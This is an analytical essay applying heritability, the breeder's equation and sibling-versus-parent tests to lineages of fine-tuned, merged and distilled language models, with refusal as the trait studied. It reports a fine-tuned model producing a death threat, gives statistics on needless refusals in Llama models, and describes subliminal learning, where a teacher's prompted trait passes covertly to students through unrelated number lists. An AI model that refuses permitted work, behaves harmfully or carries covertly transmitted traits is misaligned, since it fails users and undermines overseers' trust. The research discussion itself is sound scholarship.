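# Does heritability apply when variation in offspring is designed? Quantitative genetics and families of fine-tuned AI models

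## Heritability and the random processes behind it

Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, within one population, that is associated with genetic differences between its members. Plant and animal breeders use it to predict how much a round of selection will improve a trait, and human geneticists use it to judge how far inherited differences account for differences in height or disease risk. It is a measure from quantitative genetics, the study of traits shaped by both many genes and the environment. The arithmetic works on any population with parents and offspring, so an analyst could also calculate heritability for AI systems. Suppose that developers fine-tune ten large language models, making ten new models from each by further training, and that the hundred new models differ in how often they refuse harmful requests. The analyst could then ask how heritable refusal is.

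Refusal varies widely among real models, and it seems to run in families. Among the instruction-tuned models compared in *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 complied with about 70 per cent of clearly harmful queries. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit covering several generations and sizes of model, refusal was more stable within model families than across them.

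An analyst can calculate how much the family matters directly from the hundred models. If their refusal rates have a variance of 0.05, and differences between the ten family averages account for 0.03 of it, then the variance share of the base model (the model at the root of each family) is 60 per cent. To call that share a heritability, a geneticist also relies on facts about how organisms come to differ from their parents, and most of those facts concern chance.

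### Variance components and the breeder's equation

Geneticists write an individual's measured trait, its phenotype P, as a genetic value G plus an environmental deviation E. If G and E vary independently and their effects simply add, the variances add too:

V_P = V_G + V_E

V_P is the phenotypic variance, the total spread of the trait in the population. V_G is the genetic variance, the spread that comes from differences in genotype, and V_E is the environmental variance, which takes in everything else from nutrition to measurement error. Broad-sense heritability is the genetic part of the total:

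H² = V_G / V_P

The full equation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability* includes two more terms that may be needed for real populations. One is the variance from gene–environment interaction, which occurs when the effect of an environment depends on the genotype. The other is for gene–environment covariance, which arises, for example, when plants with genes for large size also tend to root in richer soil. Many evolutionary biologists assume that both terms are small. The geneticist Richard Lewontin argued in 1974 that they are not, and philosophers of biology have mostly sided with him.

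The genetic variance itself has parts. The additive variance V_A comes from effects that each gene copy contributes on its own. The remainder comes from combinations, either between the two copies of one gene (dominance) or between different genes (epistasis). Suppose that plants with two *a* copies of a gene are 1 unit high and plants with two *A* copies are 2 units high. If a plant with one of each is also 2 units high, instead of 1.5, the gene shows dominance. A parent hands on only one copy of each gene, so the pairings break up in every generation and only the additive part predicts offspring. Hence the narrow-sense heritability:

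h² = V_A / V_P

An organism that reproduces asexually passes on its whole genotype, including its combinations of genes. Predictions for such populations therefore use H² instead of h², as in *Spontaneous Emergence of Multicellular Heritability*, a study of cells that grow in clumps. This case is relevant to AI models because most have a single parent.

Breeders often estimate h² without genetic data. They plot each offspring's trait against the average of its two parents and fit a straight line. The slope equals h² if mating is random and nothing besides shared genes, such as a shared environment, makes relatives alike. If they use only one parent's trait, the slope is half as large.

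The slope leads directly to the breeder's equation. Let μ be the population mean and b the slope. An offspring whose parents average z then has an expected trait of μ + b(z − μ). Now let the breeder choose parents whose mean lies S above μ, a gap that geneticists call the selection differential. Averaging over the chosen parents, the offspring mean lies bS above μ. That gain is the response R, and with b = h²:

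R = h²S

LibreTexts' *The Response to Phenotypic Selection* includes an exercise based on a long-running maize selection experiment in Illinois. In 1897 the kernels had a mean oil content of 4.78 per cent. The breeders chose 24 plants with a mean of 5.2 per cent as parents, and the offspring had a mean of 5.1 per cent. The parents exceeded the original mean by 0.42 percentage points (S) and the offspring exceeded it by 0.32 (R), so the realised heritability was 0.32 / 0.42, or about 0.76.

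The derivation in *Short-term Changes in the Mean*, a textbook chapter on selection, requires three conditions. The relation between parents and offspring must be a straight line. Parents who have more offspring than expected from their trait must not also have offspring that deviate from that line in one direction. The population mean must not change without selection.

### What segregation and mutation supply

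Siblings differ genetically because of Mendelian segregation. A person carries two copies of nearly every gene, and each egg or sperm receives one of the two at random. Over thousands of genes, the effects of these random draws add up to a bell curve. Geneticists idealise this as the infinitesimal model, which treats a trait as the sum of very many tiny genetic effects. *The infinitesimal model with dominance* (2022) describes a form of the model in which the genetic part of the offspring's trait follows a normal distribution around the parents' average. The variance of that distribution does not depend on the parents' own trait values, so the genetic part of height varies as much among a tall couple's children as among a short couple's.

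The scatter among full siblings is large. In a population where height has a heritability of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 7 cm, half of the additive variance lies within families, so full siblings who share no environment still vary around their family mean with a standard deviation of about 5.4 cm.

Segregation also gives geneticists something close to an experiment. The statistician Ronald Fisher wrote in 1951 that the genotypes possible from one mating "have been beautifully randomised by the meiotic process", and *Mendelian Randomization analysis of the causal effect of adiposity on hospital costs* quotes him in defence of comparisons within families. *The Economics and Econometrics of Gene–Environment Interplay* likewise states that a child's genotype is random given the parents' genotypes. Researchers can therefore compare siblings, or children whose parents have the same genotypes,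 to separate the effect of a gene from the effects of the homes and ancestries that usually go with it. *Causal interpretations of family GWAS in the presence of heterogeneous effects* examines this design for genome-wide studies.

Mutation supplies the variants that segregation then shuffles. In a sexual species, one generation of mutation adds little variance compared with segregation, but in a clone mutation is the only source of new genetic differences. When biologists call mutations random, they mean that a mutation's usefulness does not affect its chance of occurring. Heat, for example, causes mutations, but not particularly ones that help an organism tolerate heat. Some mutations are still much more likely than others. Some sites in the genome mutate at least ten times as often as others, and ultraviolet light damages some DNA sequences more than others. Merlin (2010) points out in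 *Evolutionary Chance Mutation* that the founders of modern evolutionary theory, who held this view of randomness, already knew of large biases.

Under Merlin's test, a mutation counts as directed only if it is more probable where it is beneficial than where it is not, and also clearly more probable than harmful or neutral mutations in the same environment. In one experiment, researchers took *E. coli* bacteria with a broken gene for making the nutrient leucine and starved them of leucine. The mutation rate rose in the stretch of DNA that holds the broken gene. The biologists Eva Jablonka and Marion Lamb took such cases as evidence of non-random mutation. Merlin attributes the rise to the starving cell switching on its leucine genes, which exposes single strands of DNA there and leaves them open to damage. Such damage can break a gene as well as repair one, so the case fails the condition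 that beneficial mutations be clearly more probable than the others.

### Three properties that go by the name "random"

Biologists' use of the word "random" combines several claims about how offspring come to differ from parents. Nuño de la Rosa and Villegas (2022), in *Chances and Propensities in Evo-Devo*, separate randomness in the genome, in the resulting bodies and in the effect on fitness. They compare biased variation to a loaded die, whose sides are not equally likely although each throw is still a matter of chance. A slightly different division is more useful for heritability, because each use of heritability depends on particular properties of the changes between parent and offspring.

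Changes are *undirected* when they do not aim at the trait. Undirected changes can still push offspring to one side of their parents on average if they have a blind bias, like the die's loading. An average difference between a parent's trait and its offspring's is called transmission bias, whether it comes from aim or from a blind bias, and a formula that assumes no such difference fails equally in both cases. Aimed changes can also leave the mean unchanged, as when half of all breeders push a trait up and half push it down by the same amount.

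Changes are *independent* when the change an offspring receives does not depend on the parent's trait, the rest of its genome or its surroundings. The random segregation of alleles comes close to this, but mutation may not. According to *Evolutionary honing in and mutational replacement*, the probability of each heritable change depends on interactions among the genes already present, so a mutation can depend on its genetic background without being a response to the organism's needs.

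Changes are *stable* when they come from the same distribution from one generation to the next. In *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation*, Hill (2010) notes that under the infinitesimal model the scatter within families changes only through inbreeding. Hill calls the model biologically unrealistic but defends it because it works, though not in every case. In mouse selection experiments, its predictions fitted feed intake rather poorly in one line but fitted excellently in another line whose body fat had changed fourfold.

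An analyst who wants only to describe one population at one time does not need most of this. Geneticists estimate the heritability of milk yield in dairy cattle, for example, even though the cattle come from decades of deliberate breeding. The estimate does require that the cows' genes be independent of their surroundings. If farmers give the best feed to the cows with the best genes, part of the feed's effect is counted as genetic.

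Predicting a child from its parent requires different conditions. If every child model refuses 5 percentage points more often than its parent, the parent–offspring line moves up but its slope stays the same. The slope can change when the size of the shift depends on the parent. For example, if developers correct lax parents more than strict ones, the slope falls, although the children may have inherited their parents' weights just as faithfully. The slope also has to be stable across generations if the analyst applies it to a new one.

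The breeder's equation is the least robust of the standard tools. In the maize example, if good weather had added 0.1 points of oil to every plant in the second season, selection would account for only 0.22 of the 0.32 points gained, and the heritability would be about 0.52 instead of 0.76. Transmission bias distorts the calculation in the same way, so goal-directed change is a serious problem for the equation. *An exact form of the breeder's equation* gives the bias separate terms. Over *n* generations of constant selection, the equation predicts a total gain of *n*h²S, which also requires the changes to be stable. In Illinois they were stable enough for the high-oil line to rise almost linearly, from 4.7 per cent oil in 1896 to 22.1 per cent in 2004.

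Comparisons between siblings depend above all on independence. They show the effect of a gene because chance, rather than anyone's judgement about the child, decided who received it.

### How developers make child models

A language model's behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. Developers produce a base model by pretraining, which adjusts the weights step by step until the model predicts text well. Fine-tuning starts from a copy of a parent model's weights and continues training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In merging, developers combine the weights of two or more related models, often by averaging them, so a child can have several parents. Distillation trains a child on a parent's outputs, so behaviour can pass between them even if they share no weights. Which of these things should count as genotype and which as environment is a separate question.

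Nothing in model averaging, fine-tuning or distillation corresponds to segregation. Averaging the same two models in the same proportions gives the same child every time. In fine-tuning and distillation, the differences between parent and child come largely from the data, objective and settings that the developer picks.

Developers often choose a training recipe for its effect on the trait being studied. OpenAI trained its o3 model to refuse unsafe requests and its later GPT-5 Thinking model with "safe completions", which focus on whether the answer is safe. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) also describes a matched pair of models that OpenAI researchers built to differ only in this part of the training. Biologists would not call such a change undirected. The switch from o3 to GPT-5 also breaks stability, because a parent–offspring slope estimated from the years of refusal training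 describes a process that the company has since replaced.

Fine-tuning can also cause tilts that nobody intended. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that GPT-4o mini, after fine-tuning on a general set of instructions and answers called Dolly, produced a death threat and sexual insults, which were not seen from the original model. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) gives an example of ordinary fine-tuning that turned a safe answer into an unsafe one. It also gives examples where the fine-tuned model's text was too incoherent for a reliable safety verdict, so part of an apparent drift can come from faulty measurement.

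Independence can fail in two ways. First, the same recipe may act differently on different parents. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) studied self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs. One recipe raised the rate of refusing political requests to 0.834 in a Qwen model but only to 0.560 in an R1 model. Second, developers may give different parents different recipes, and then the recipes alone can produce a family resemblance.

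*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* found resemblances within model families that could be mistaken for inheritance. On ToxiGen, a set of statements about demographic groups, Meta's Llama models kept harmful outputs below 0.12 per cent across generations, while their rate of needless refusals rose from 6.62 per cent in Llama-2-7B to 8.61 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen models kept needless refusals low throughout. But Meta pretrained Llama 3.1 afresh, so it inherited no weights from Llama 2, and the paper attributes the family pattern to the safety training that follows pretraining. In biological terms, the models are more like unrelated children who grow up in the same household. Outsiders can seldom check the cause of such a resemblance because, as *Refuse without Refusal* notes, companies do not disclose the data and methods behind their released models.

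Fine-tuning still involves some chance, because the order of the examples and other details of a run vary with the random seed. In *Modal Aphasia* (2025), researchers trained image-generating models to refuse prompts about feet and repeated the training with three seeds. All the models refused the plain word most of the time. Only one ever refused "secondary balance units", a rare expression that also referred to feet, and the researchers concluded that correct refusal depended on chance. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* likewise reports the spread in harmfulness across five similarly fine-tuned models. This variation between runs is the closest thing to Mendelian scatter in model families. Measuring it for refusal would require running one recipe on one parent many times, since three or five runs give only a rough estimate.

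## Deciding what counts as genotype, environment and offspring

To calculate H² for refusal, an analyst first has to assign each influence on a model to either V_G or V_E. Geneticists seldom dwell on this step because DNA is the obvious genotype. In a model family, the genotype could be the weights, the identity of the base model, or the recorded metadata. If it is the identity of the base model, every descendant of Llama-3.1-8B has the same genotype. The metadata includes the field on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, where an uploader can name the model that a new one came from.

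The possible definitions of genotype suit different kinds of data. If the genotype is the weights, nearly every model has its own genotype, and the analyst has to test each one under several conditions, much as a breeder plants cuttings of one shrub in several plots. Using the base model as the genotype sorts many models into a few large groups and requires no access to weights. Metadata cover far more models than anyone could test, and researchers have used them to measure how similar related models are, but each entry depends on what the uploader reported.

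The fine-tuning recipe is harder to classify. It looks like an environmental treatment because a developer applies it to an existing model, as a farmer applies fertiliser, and can apply the same recipe to several base models. But it also resembles a mutation because it changes the weights, and anyone who later fine-tunes the child model starts from those changed weights.

### One set of models, two heritabilities

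Suppose that developers fine-tune two base models, A and B, each with a plain recipe and with a strict one. They then run each of the four child models with and without a system prompt, a text that a deployer places ahead of every conversation. Here the prompt urges caution. The refusal rates, in per cent, are:

| Base model | Recipe | Without the prompt | With the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | plain | 10 | 30 |
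| A | strict | 50 | 70 |
| B | plain | 30 | 50 |
| B | strict | 70 | 90 |

The eight rates have a variance of 600. Because the effects add, this divides into 100 from the base model, 400 from the recipe and 100 from the prompt. If the genotype is the base model's identity, the recipe and the prompt are both environment, and H² is 100/600, or 17 per cent. If the genotype is the finished weights, the recipe's variance counts towards V_G, and H² is 500/600, or 83 per cent. Both figures are correct for the same eight rates, so more data would not settle which one to use.

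The way developers make the next generation determines what counts as genotype and what counts as environment. If they use the four finished models as parents, fine-tune them for a task that doesn't affect refusal, and add the cautious prompt at random, the expected slope of the new models' refusal rates on their parents' rates is 0.83. If they return to A and B and assign recipes and prompts at random, the expected slope is 0.17, because an old model and a new one from the same base have only that base in common.

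Both patterns occur. In *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, Shang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected families in which TwinLlama-3.1-8B, itself a fine-tuned model, is the parent of TwinLlama-3.1-8B-DPO. In such a chain the recipe behaves as a mutation. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) examined documented descendants that include Llama-2-7B-chat and CodeLlama-7B. These two both start from Llama-2-7B, so neither contains the other's recipe. An analyst who compares only such siblings can reasonably treat the recipe as environment.

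### Acquired traits

Biologists can usually count an animal's experiences as environment because the body does not rewrite the genes in its eggs and sperm. In the 1880s the biologist August Weismann cut off the tails of several generations of mice, and their young still grew tails. Some chemical marks on DNA pass between generations, but they are exceptions.

Weights have no such separation. Training stores what a model learns in the same numbers that a developer copies to start a child model. If fine-tuning makes a model refuse more, every copy also refuses more until further training changes that. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) allows a partial separation. It freezes the original weights W₀ and trains a small addition, so that the working weights are W₀ + (α/r)BA, where A and B are small matrices, r is their rank and α sets the size of the change. If a developer shares the addition as a separate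 file, the next developer can leave it out, and the child model then doesn't inherit the acquired behaviour.

A system prompt doesn't change a model's weights. Someone who copies the model and writes a new prompt gets none of the old prompt's effect, so the prompt fits well as an environment in the biological sense. Default prompts are harder to classify. Qwen2.5 models have one that gives the model's name and maker, and later users inherit it unless they replace it, rather like a household custom.

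### Merged and distilled models

Breeders average two parents' traits equally, whereas a developer who merges models chooses the proportions. According to *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026), the common merging methods make each block of the child's weights a linear or nearly linear combination of the parents' blocks, with proportions that sum to one. Monarch-7B, for example, combines three parents in the proportions 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. If the parents' refusal rates are z₁, z₂ and z₃, the natural parental average is 0.36z₁ + 0.34z₂ + 0.30z₃.

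Some merged models have no single set of parental proportions. NeuralPipe-7B blends two parents in proportions that change from layer to layer. One parent supplies none of the attention weights at one end of the network and all of them at the other, and the blend of the remaining weights runs in the opposite direction. Averaging weights also need not average behaviour, so even for Monarch-7B the weighted mean is an assumption to test. Most of this difficulty disappears if genotype means which base model a model comes from. Both of NeuralPipe-7B's parents are fine-tuned versions of Mistral, so it still belongs to the Mistral family.

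A distilled model's weights may not show any link to its teacher. Thakur and Khoury built a score that compares the weights of two models and is near 1 when they share a weight ancestor. Among small GPT-2 models, fine-tuned, pruned and compressed descendants all scored at least 0.855. Distilled students averaged 0.002, no higher than unrelated models, even though distillation had made their top predictions match the teacher's 1.4 percentage points more often. Thakur and Khoury therefore do not count a student trained from fresh weights as a descendant of its teacher.

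That definition works for investigating copying, but it is too narrow for studying traits. Many student models start from a pretrained model, so they have one parent by weights and another by outputs. The teacher's influence can make its students resemble each other. *TokenPrint* (2026) describes a fingerprint that identifies related models from their outputs. For one Qwen-based model distilled from DeepSeek's R1, the closest match was another R1 distillation with a different Qwen base, ahead of the model's own base.

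### Subliminal learning

Outputs can also pass on traits unrelated to their content, an effect that Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 and named subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A system prompt tells the teacher model to love cats. The teacher then continues lists of three-digit numbers, and the researchers discard any answer that contains anything else. The researchers then fine-tune a student model on the remaining lists, without giving it the prompt. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes answers with cats.

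System prompts otherwise stay separate from a model's weights, but here a prompt given to the teacher ends up as a lasting change in the student's weights. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises one explanation, in which the prompt acts roughly like adding a fixed vector to the teacher's internal activations, and the student learns a similar vector as it imitates the teacher's numbers.

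Cloud and colleagues found that transfer through numbers largely required the teacher and student to share a base model. They argue theoretically that, under suitable conditions, a student with the teacher's starting weights moves towards the teacher when it trains on the teacher's outputs, even if those outputs are unrelated to the trait. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested the requirement on small Pythia models. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97 per cent of students ended with a stronger preference for the chosen animal than any control student, and the median gain among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the two models differed in both initial weights and the order of their pretraining data, only 19 per cent of students exceeded every control student, with a median gain of 0.8 points.

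Larger models show the same contrast. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), researchers trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on one million number sequences from a Qwen teacher. The Qwen student named cats in 57 to 80 per cent of its answers, and the Llama student in a few per cent. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. Skills can also transfer. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student that trained on a skilled teacher's answers to unrelated instructions improved its accuracy at counting letters by 32.5 points, to 59.8 per cent. A student with a different base model scored 9.5 per cent, against 9.3 per cent for its control.

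A shared starting model therefore greatly strengthens transfer through sampled numbers, although it is not necessary. The evidence is weaker for other kinds of distillation. When Tang and colleagues trained students on the teacher's full probabilities for each next word, students that shared the teacher's starting model had no consistent advantage. Nief and colleagues regard the whole phenomenon as a fragile product of LoRA, because in their tests it disappeared under full fine-tuning and usually also when the system prompt differed between training and testing. Tang and colleagues obtained it under full fine-tuning, so LoRA is not essential, but the effect's fragility makes its size hard to predict.

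For a family that includes distilled models, the analyst should record both the base model and the teacher, and should not expect their effects to add. Tang and colleagues also distilled between models saved at different stages of one pretraining run. A teacher factor multiplied by a student factor, with a correction for how close the two stages were, accounted for 95 to 98 per cent of the variation in transfer in Pythia, and this kind of multiplication is a form of interaction.

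### When the base model determines the recipe

In the constructed example, each base model received both recipes. Real developers often test a base model first and choose the training to suit it. If the genotype is base-model identity, this matching produces gene–environment covariance, and the analyst has to decide where to count it. Defining the genotype as the finished weights avoids the problem, because the recipe is then already part of the genotype.

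Lynch and Bourrat (2017), in *Interpreting Heritability Causally*, propose to trace the covariance to its origin. They divide the environment into an intermediate part E₁, which genetic differences influence, and an independent part E₂. Covariance with E₁ counts towards heritability:

H² = (V_G + 2Cov(G, E₁)) / V_T

V_T is the total variance of the trait, the same quantity as V_P. Their reasoning adapts the biologist David Haig's definition of environment as only what the genetic alternatives under comparison have in common. Anything that differs because of the genes then counts as one of their effects, even if it lies outside the body.

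Behavioural geneticists distinguish passive, reactive and active covariance between genes and environment. Covariance is passive when parents provide both the genes and a home that their own genes helped to shape. Lynch and Bourrat exclude this kind from heritability because variation among the parents causes it, not variation among the children. Covariance is reactive when other people respond to a genetic difference. In one thought experiment, a nation refuses to send red-haired children to school, and their reading suffers. Covariance is active when individuals seek out their own surroundings, as when a gene makes some children enjoy the smell of books and so they read more. Many authors call the red-hair case environmental but disagree about cases like the book-smell one. Lynch and Bourrat argue that both have the same causal structure, so both count towards heritability.

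A developer who gives a base model a strict recipe because it complies too readily resembles the nation with its red-haired children. The base model's behaviour prompts the choice and the choice changes refusal, so under the rule the resulting covariance is attributed to the base model. A company that applies its house recipe to its own base models, whatever their behaviour, creates covariance closer to the passive kind, which counts as environmental under the rule. Self-distillation resembles the active kind, because a model generates its own training data. The same table of models and recipes could come from any of these histories, so an analyst cannot apply the rule without knowing why developers chose each recipe.

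The formula also doesn't match the argument behind it. Hair genes have no direct effect on reading, so if G means the genes' direct contribution, V_G and the covariance are both zero in the red-hair case, and so is H². But the argument implies a positive heritability, because the genes cause the difference in schooling. To match it, an analyst would have to add the variance of E₁ itself. The mismatch matters most when developers compensate for a base model's leanings, because the covariance is then negative and the formula can give a negative heritability.

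The philosophers Ned Block and Gerald Dworkin reject the rule because they think it violates ordinary ideas of causation. Block would count only "direct" heritability, where the causal chain stays inside the individual's body. Lynch and Bourrat reply that nobody has explained why the body's boundary should matter. Drawing the line there would also exclude traits such as extroversion, which develop partly through dealings with others.

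Another proposal is to call a difference environmental whenever someone could remove it by changing the environment. Lynch and Bourrat give phenylketonuria, a metabolic disorder that causes intellectual disability, as a counterexample. A special diet prevents much of the harm, yet geneticists consider it a standard example of a genetic disease.

Lynch and Bourrat suspect that judgments about blame explain much of the resistance. They describe a 1992 study in which the psychologist Mark Alicke asked people about a speeding driver who crashed. Respondents cited the driver as the cause much less often when the other contributing factor was a blameworthy person than when it was a tree branch hiding a stop sign. In *Heritability and causal reasoning* (2017), Lynch likewise argues that ideas of agency and blame influence causal intuitions about gene–environment covariance. An AI company is also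 an agent that people can blame, which may be why they attribute a model's refusals to it. The company may well be responsible for them, but that does not show whether differences between base models led to the differences in recipes.

For model families, prediction is a better reason than blame to reject the rule. A company's policy determines which recipe a base model gets, and that policy can change at any time. A firm that plans to apply its own recipe to two base models needs to know how they differ under that recipe, which it cannot learn from a heritability that includes other developers' reactions. Lynch and Bourrat accept that a heritability holds only for the population and range of environments studied. Their rule is therefore useful for explaining how released models came to differ, but not for choosing a base model. Developers can also measure the difference directly by giving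 both base models the same recipe, whereas geneticists who study people usually have to argue from thought experiments.

### Inferring parentage when records are missing

All of these choices assume that the analyst knows which model came from which. Bin Adil and Aamir cite a measurement that more than 60 per cent of models on Hugging Face have no documented parent, and the site does not verify the parents that are listed. In a small sample, mistakes in these records can change the estimates substantially. If the record in the constructed example wrongly listed the plain child of B as a child of A, the share of variance attributed to the base model would rise from 17 to 50 per cent.

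Open weights provide the best evidence of a model's parentage. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool samples 100 to 300 megabytes of a model instead of downloading about 15 gigabytes. In their main test, it picked the right parent from eight candidates for all 13 models and raised no false alarms among 107 unrelated pairs, though they caution that the test is small. The tool found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, whose makers had expanded its parent from 32 layers to 48, and no method based on weights can detect distillation. For merged models, the tool can estimate each parent's share, and its estimates for Monarch-7B were within 0.011. But the user has to supply the right candidates. In another case, where the list included grandparents but not the true parent, the tool gave one grandparent a share of 0.44.

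It is easier to establish that two models are related than to establish which is the parent. Thakur and Khoury's score is symmetric, so it can't show which of the two is the parent. Shang and colleagues trained a system to distinguish parents from more distant ancestors. In image classifiers, similarity peaked at 0.83 to 0.88 for parents, 0.54 to 0.57 for grandparents and 0.39 to 0.45 for great-grandparents, while unrelated pairs mostly fell below 0.20. For language models, the system detected 97 per cent of true relationships in a Llama family and 99 per cent in a Qwen family, with false-positive rates of 2 and 1 per cent. Among image classifiers, distillation lowered the detection rate from 99 per cent to 76 per cent when the student was fairly accurate and to 36 per cent when it was poor.

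If the weights are closed, the analyst must rely on outputs. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, use the probability that a model assigns to texts. Fine-tuning on a task raises the probability of that task's training examples, and later descendants keep some of the increase. A child should therefore differ from its true parent on only one task, the one it was trained on last, while a more distant relative should differ on several tasks or in the opposite direction. Their main method scores every possible pair on this basis and selects the family tree with the highest total.

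With the original training examples, the method identified 74 per cent of parents correctly, against about 17 per cent by chance. With other examples of the same tasks, accuracy fell to 56 per cent. Distances between the models' weights recovered every parent–child link in the same trees, but not which model in each pair was the parent. The method assumes that the analyst knows the base model and the list of tasks and has every intermediate model. It excludes merges.

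Simpler outputs give only a rough guide to a model's family. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) reports that answers of a single token (a word or part of one) placed models in their documented family 59.5 per cent of the time, against 18.4 per cent by chance. *TokenPrint* ranked the documented base model first among 33 candidates for one of five models and second for the other four.

Inferring parentage from outputs also makes heritability estimates partly circular. If an analyst assigns parents by similarity of behaviour and then measures how closely children's behaviour resembles their parents', part of the resemblance comes from the method of assignment. Comparing weights avoids this problem and is the better basis for a family tree wherever the weights are open. For closed models, the analyst can at least infer parentage from prompts unrelated to the trait under study.

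## Testing whether changes between parent and child models have a direction

With a family tree of models, an analyst can check whether changes from parent to child tend in the same direction. If the developers who fine-tuned one parent model all lowered its refusal rate, the children should resemble each other more than they resemble the parent. If the children instead changed independently, with no shared direction, two siblings would usually differ more from each other than either does from the parent.

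### The sibling-versus-parent test

Let z be the parent's trait. Suppose that every child receives the same shift m, which is the transmission bias within this family, plus a deviation e of its own. The deviations average zero, have variance s² and are independent of each other:

z₁ = z + m + e₁

z₂ = z + m + e₂

Subtracting the parent from the first child leaves m + e₁. The square of this is m² + 2me₁ + e₁². The middle term averages zero, so the expected squared distance between parent and child is m² + s². Subtracting one sibling from the other leaves e₁ − e₂, because the shift cancels, and the expected squared distance between siblings is 2s². Siblings are therefore closer to each other than to their parent only if 2s² < m² + s², which simplifies to

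m² > s²

The same condition holds for several traits, with m² as the sum of the squared shifts and s² as the sum of the variances.

Suppose a parent refuses 60 per cent of harmful requests and its four children refuse 48, 52, 46 and 54 per cent. The squared distances from the parent are 144, 64, 196 and 36, with an average of 110. The six sibling pairs have an average squared distance of 26.7, and half of that, 13.3, estimates s². Subtracting 13.3 from 110 gives an m² of 96.7, or a shared shift of just under 10 points. The siblings are much closer to each other than to the parent, so the changes have a direction.

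A negative result is much less informative. If the shift is 3 points and the standard deviation of the scatter is 5, the average squared difference is 9 + 25 = 34 between parent and child and 50 between siblings, so the siblings are farther apart even though every child received the same shift. An analyst who has the trait values can run a more sensitive check by comparing the average change with its standard error. In the family of four, the average change is −10 points with a standard error of 1.8. The sibling comparison is most useful when the analyst has only distances between models, such as the share of prompts on which two models disagree.

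### Siblings and parents on Hugging Face

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, made this comparison with the records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. They treated each model's metadata as its DNA. The metadata is structured text that lists the model's licence, task, languages, software library and other tags. For their main measure, they counted the terms in each record, gave rarer terms more weight and calculated the cosine of the angle between the resulting lists of numbers for two records. Records with the same mix of terms score 1.

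For the family comparisons, the researchers kept only fine-tuning links. They left out merged models, adapters (small add-on files such as those LoRA produces) and quantised copies, which store the same weights at lower precision. The remaining family trees contain 191,072 parent–child links and 119.8 million sibling pairs. A single parent with 500 children accounts for 124,750 sibling pairs, so the researchers sampled pairs, choosing each parent with probability proportional to the number of pairs it contributes. They sampled larger groups in the same way, such as a parent with two children or a grandparent, parent and child, and measured the similarity of every pair inside each group.

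Related models were much more alike than random pairs, and similarity fell as the number of generations between two models grew. But siblings were more similar to each other than either was to the parent. Laufer and colleagues point out that random mutation in an asexual species would produce the opposite pattern, and they conclude that mutations in model families are fast and directed. They repeated the analysis using simple term counts and letter-by-letter edits, on both the metadata and the model cards (the documents that describe each model). All six versions showed the same general trend. In one arrangement of four models, however, a parent–child pair was more alike than a pair of siblings.

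### Licences, tasks and languages

The study also followed single traits from parent to child. Licences differed between parent and child in 14.98 per cent of 320,065 inheritances. For 140 pairs among the 20 most common licences, the researchers recorded which way most of the changes went, then looked for the ordering of licences that best fitted these directions. The best ordering agreed with 132 of the 140 directions and with 84 per cent of the individual changes. It starts with the licences of Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama models, which restrict use, and places the more permissive Apache 2.0 later. According to the conference abstract of *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, these changes often violate the parent's licence.

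A model's task, such as translation or image classification, changed in 23 per cent of parent-child pairs. Of these changes, 95 per cent followed one ordering, from basic tasks such as filling in missing words, through translation and text generation, to classification and reinforcement learning. Language tags drifted towards English, and while base models often list many languages, their descendants tend to list one or a few. Child models' cards were about half as long as their parents', and about 30 per cent of derivative models had cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated".

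Laufer and colleagues compare the licence ordering with a baseline of about half, which is what they expect if changes are random. This baseline is too low, because they chose the ordering after seeing the changes. With three licences and random directions between them, the best ordering would match 92 per cent of the directions on average. The result for twenty licences is still far beyond chance, because the probability that any possible ordering would match 132 of 140 random directions is less than one in a billion.

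The ordering does not show that licences evolve step by step. It could also arise if uploaders ignored the parent's licence and all chose with the same probabilities, most often picking Apache 2.0. Between any two licences, more changes would then go towards the one with the higher ratio of its share among children to its share among parents. Ranking the licences by that ratio would give a perfect ordering, even though no child had inherited its licence.

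### How records can make siblings alike

The licence and task results are good evidence of direction, but they cannot easily explain why siblings resemble each other more than they resemble their parent. In the case most favourable to that explanation, a share u of a parent's children change their licence and all switch to the same new one. A child then matches its parent with probability 1 − u. Two siblings match if both changed or neither did, which has probability u² + (1 − u)². Siblings therefore match more often than parent and child only if u is above one half. At the licence rate of 15 per cent, siblings would match 74.5 per cent of the time and parent and child 85 per cent. At the task rate of 23 per cent, the figures would be 65 and 77 per cent.

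Changes could still make siblings alike if they were concentrated in a few families where nearly every child changed. Otherwise the resemblance has to come from entries that most children in a family alter in the same way. Hugging Face creates some of these itself by giving fine-tuned models a tag that names their parent, so siblings share a term that the parent's own record lacks. In the test, this gives a large m with almost no s, even if all the children behave exactly like the parent.

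Software also gives models some of the same entries, since developers who use the same fine-tuning library get the same library tag and often the same card template. Laufer and colleagues warn that changes to Hugging Face's fields affect what uploaders report. They also note that the site gave every model uploaded before March 2022 the same creation date, which could inflate the similarity between older models. An analyst could remove the parent's name, the dates and the automatic tags before comparing records. If siblings were still more similar to each other than to the parent, the evidence for directed changes by developers would be stronger.

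The average weights each family by its number of sibling pairs, so a few parents with hundreds of children dominate it. The fine-tuning of these popular parents may well be unusually uniform. To describe a typical family, an analyst would calculate m² and s² for each family separately and then compare the families.
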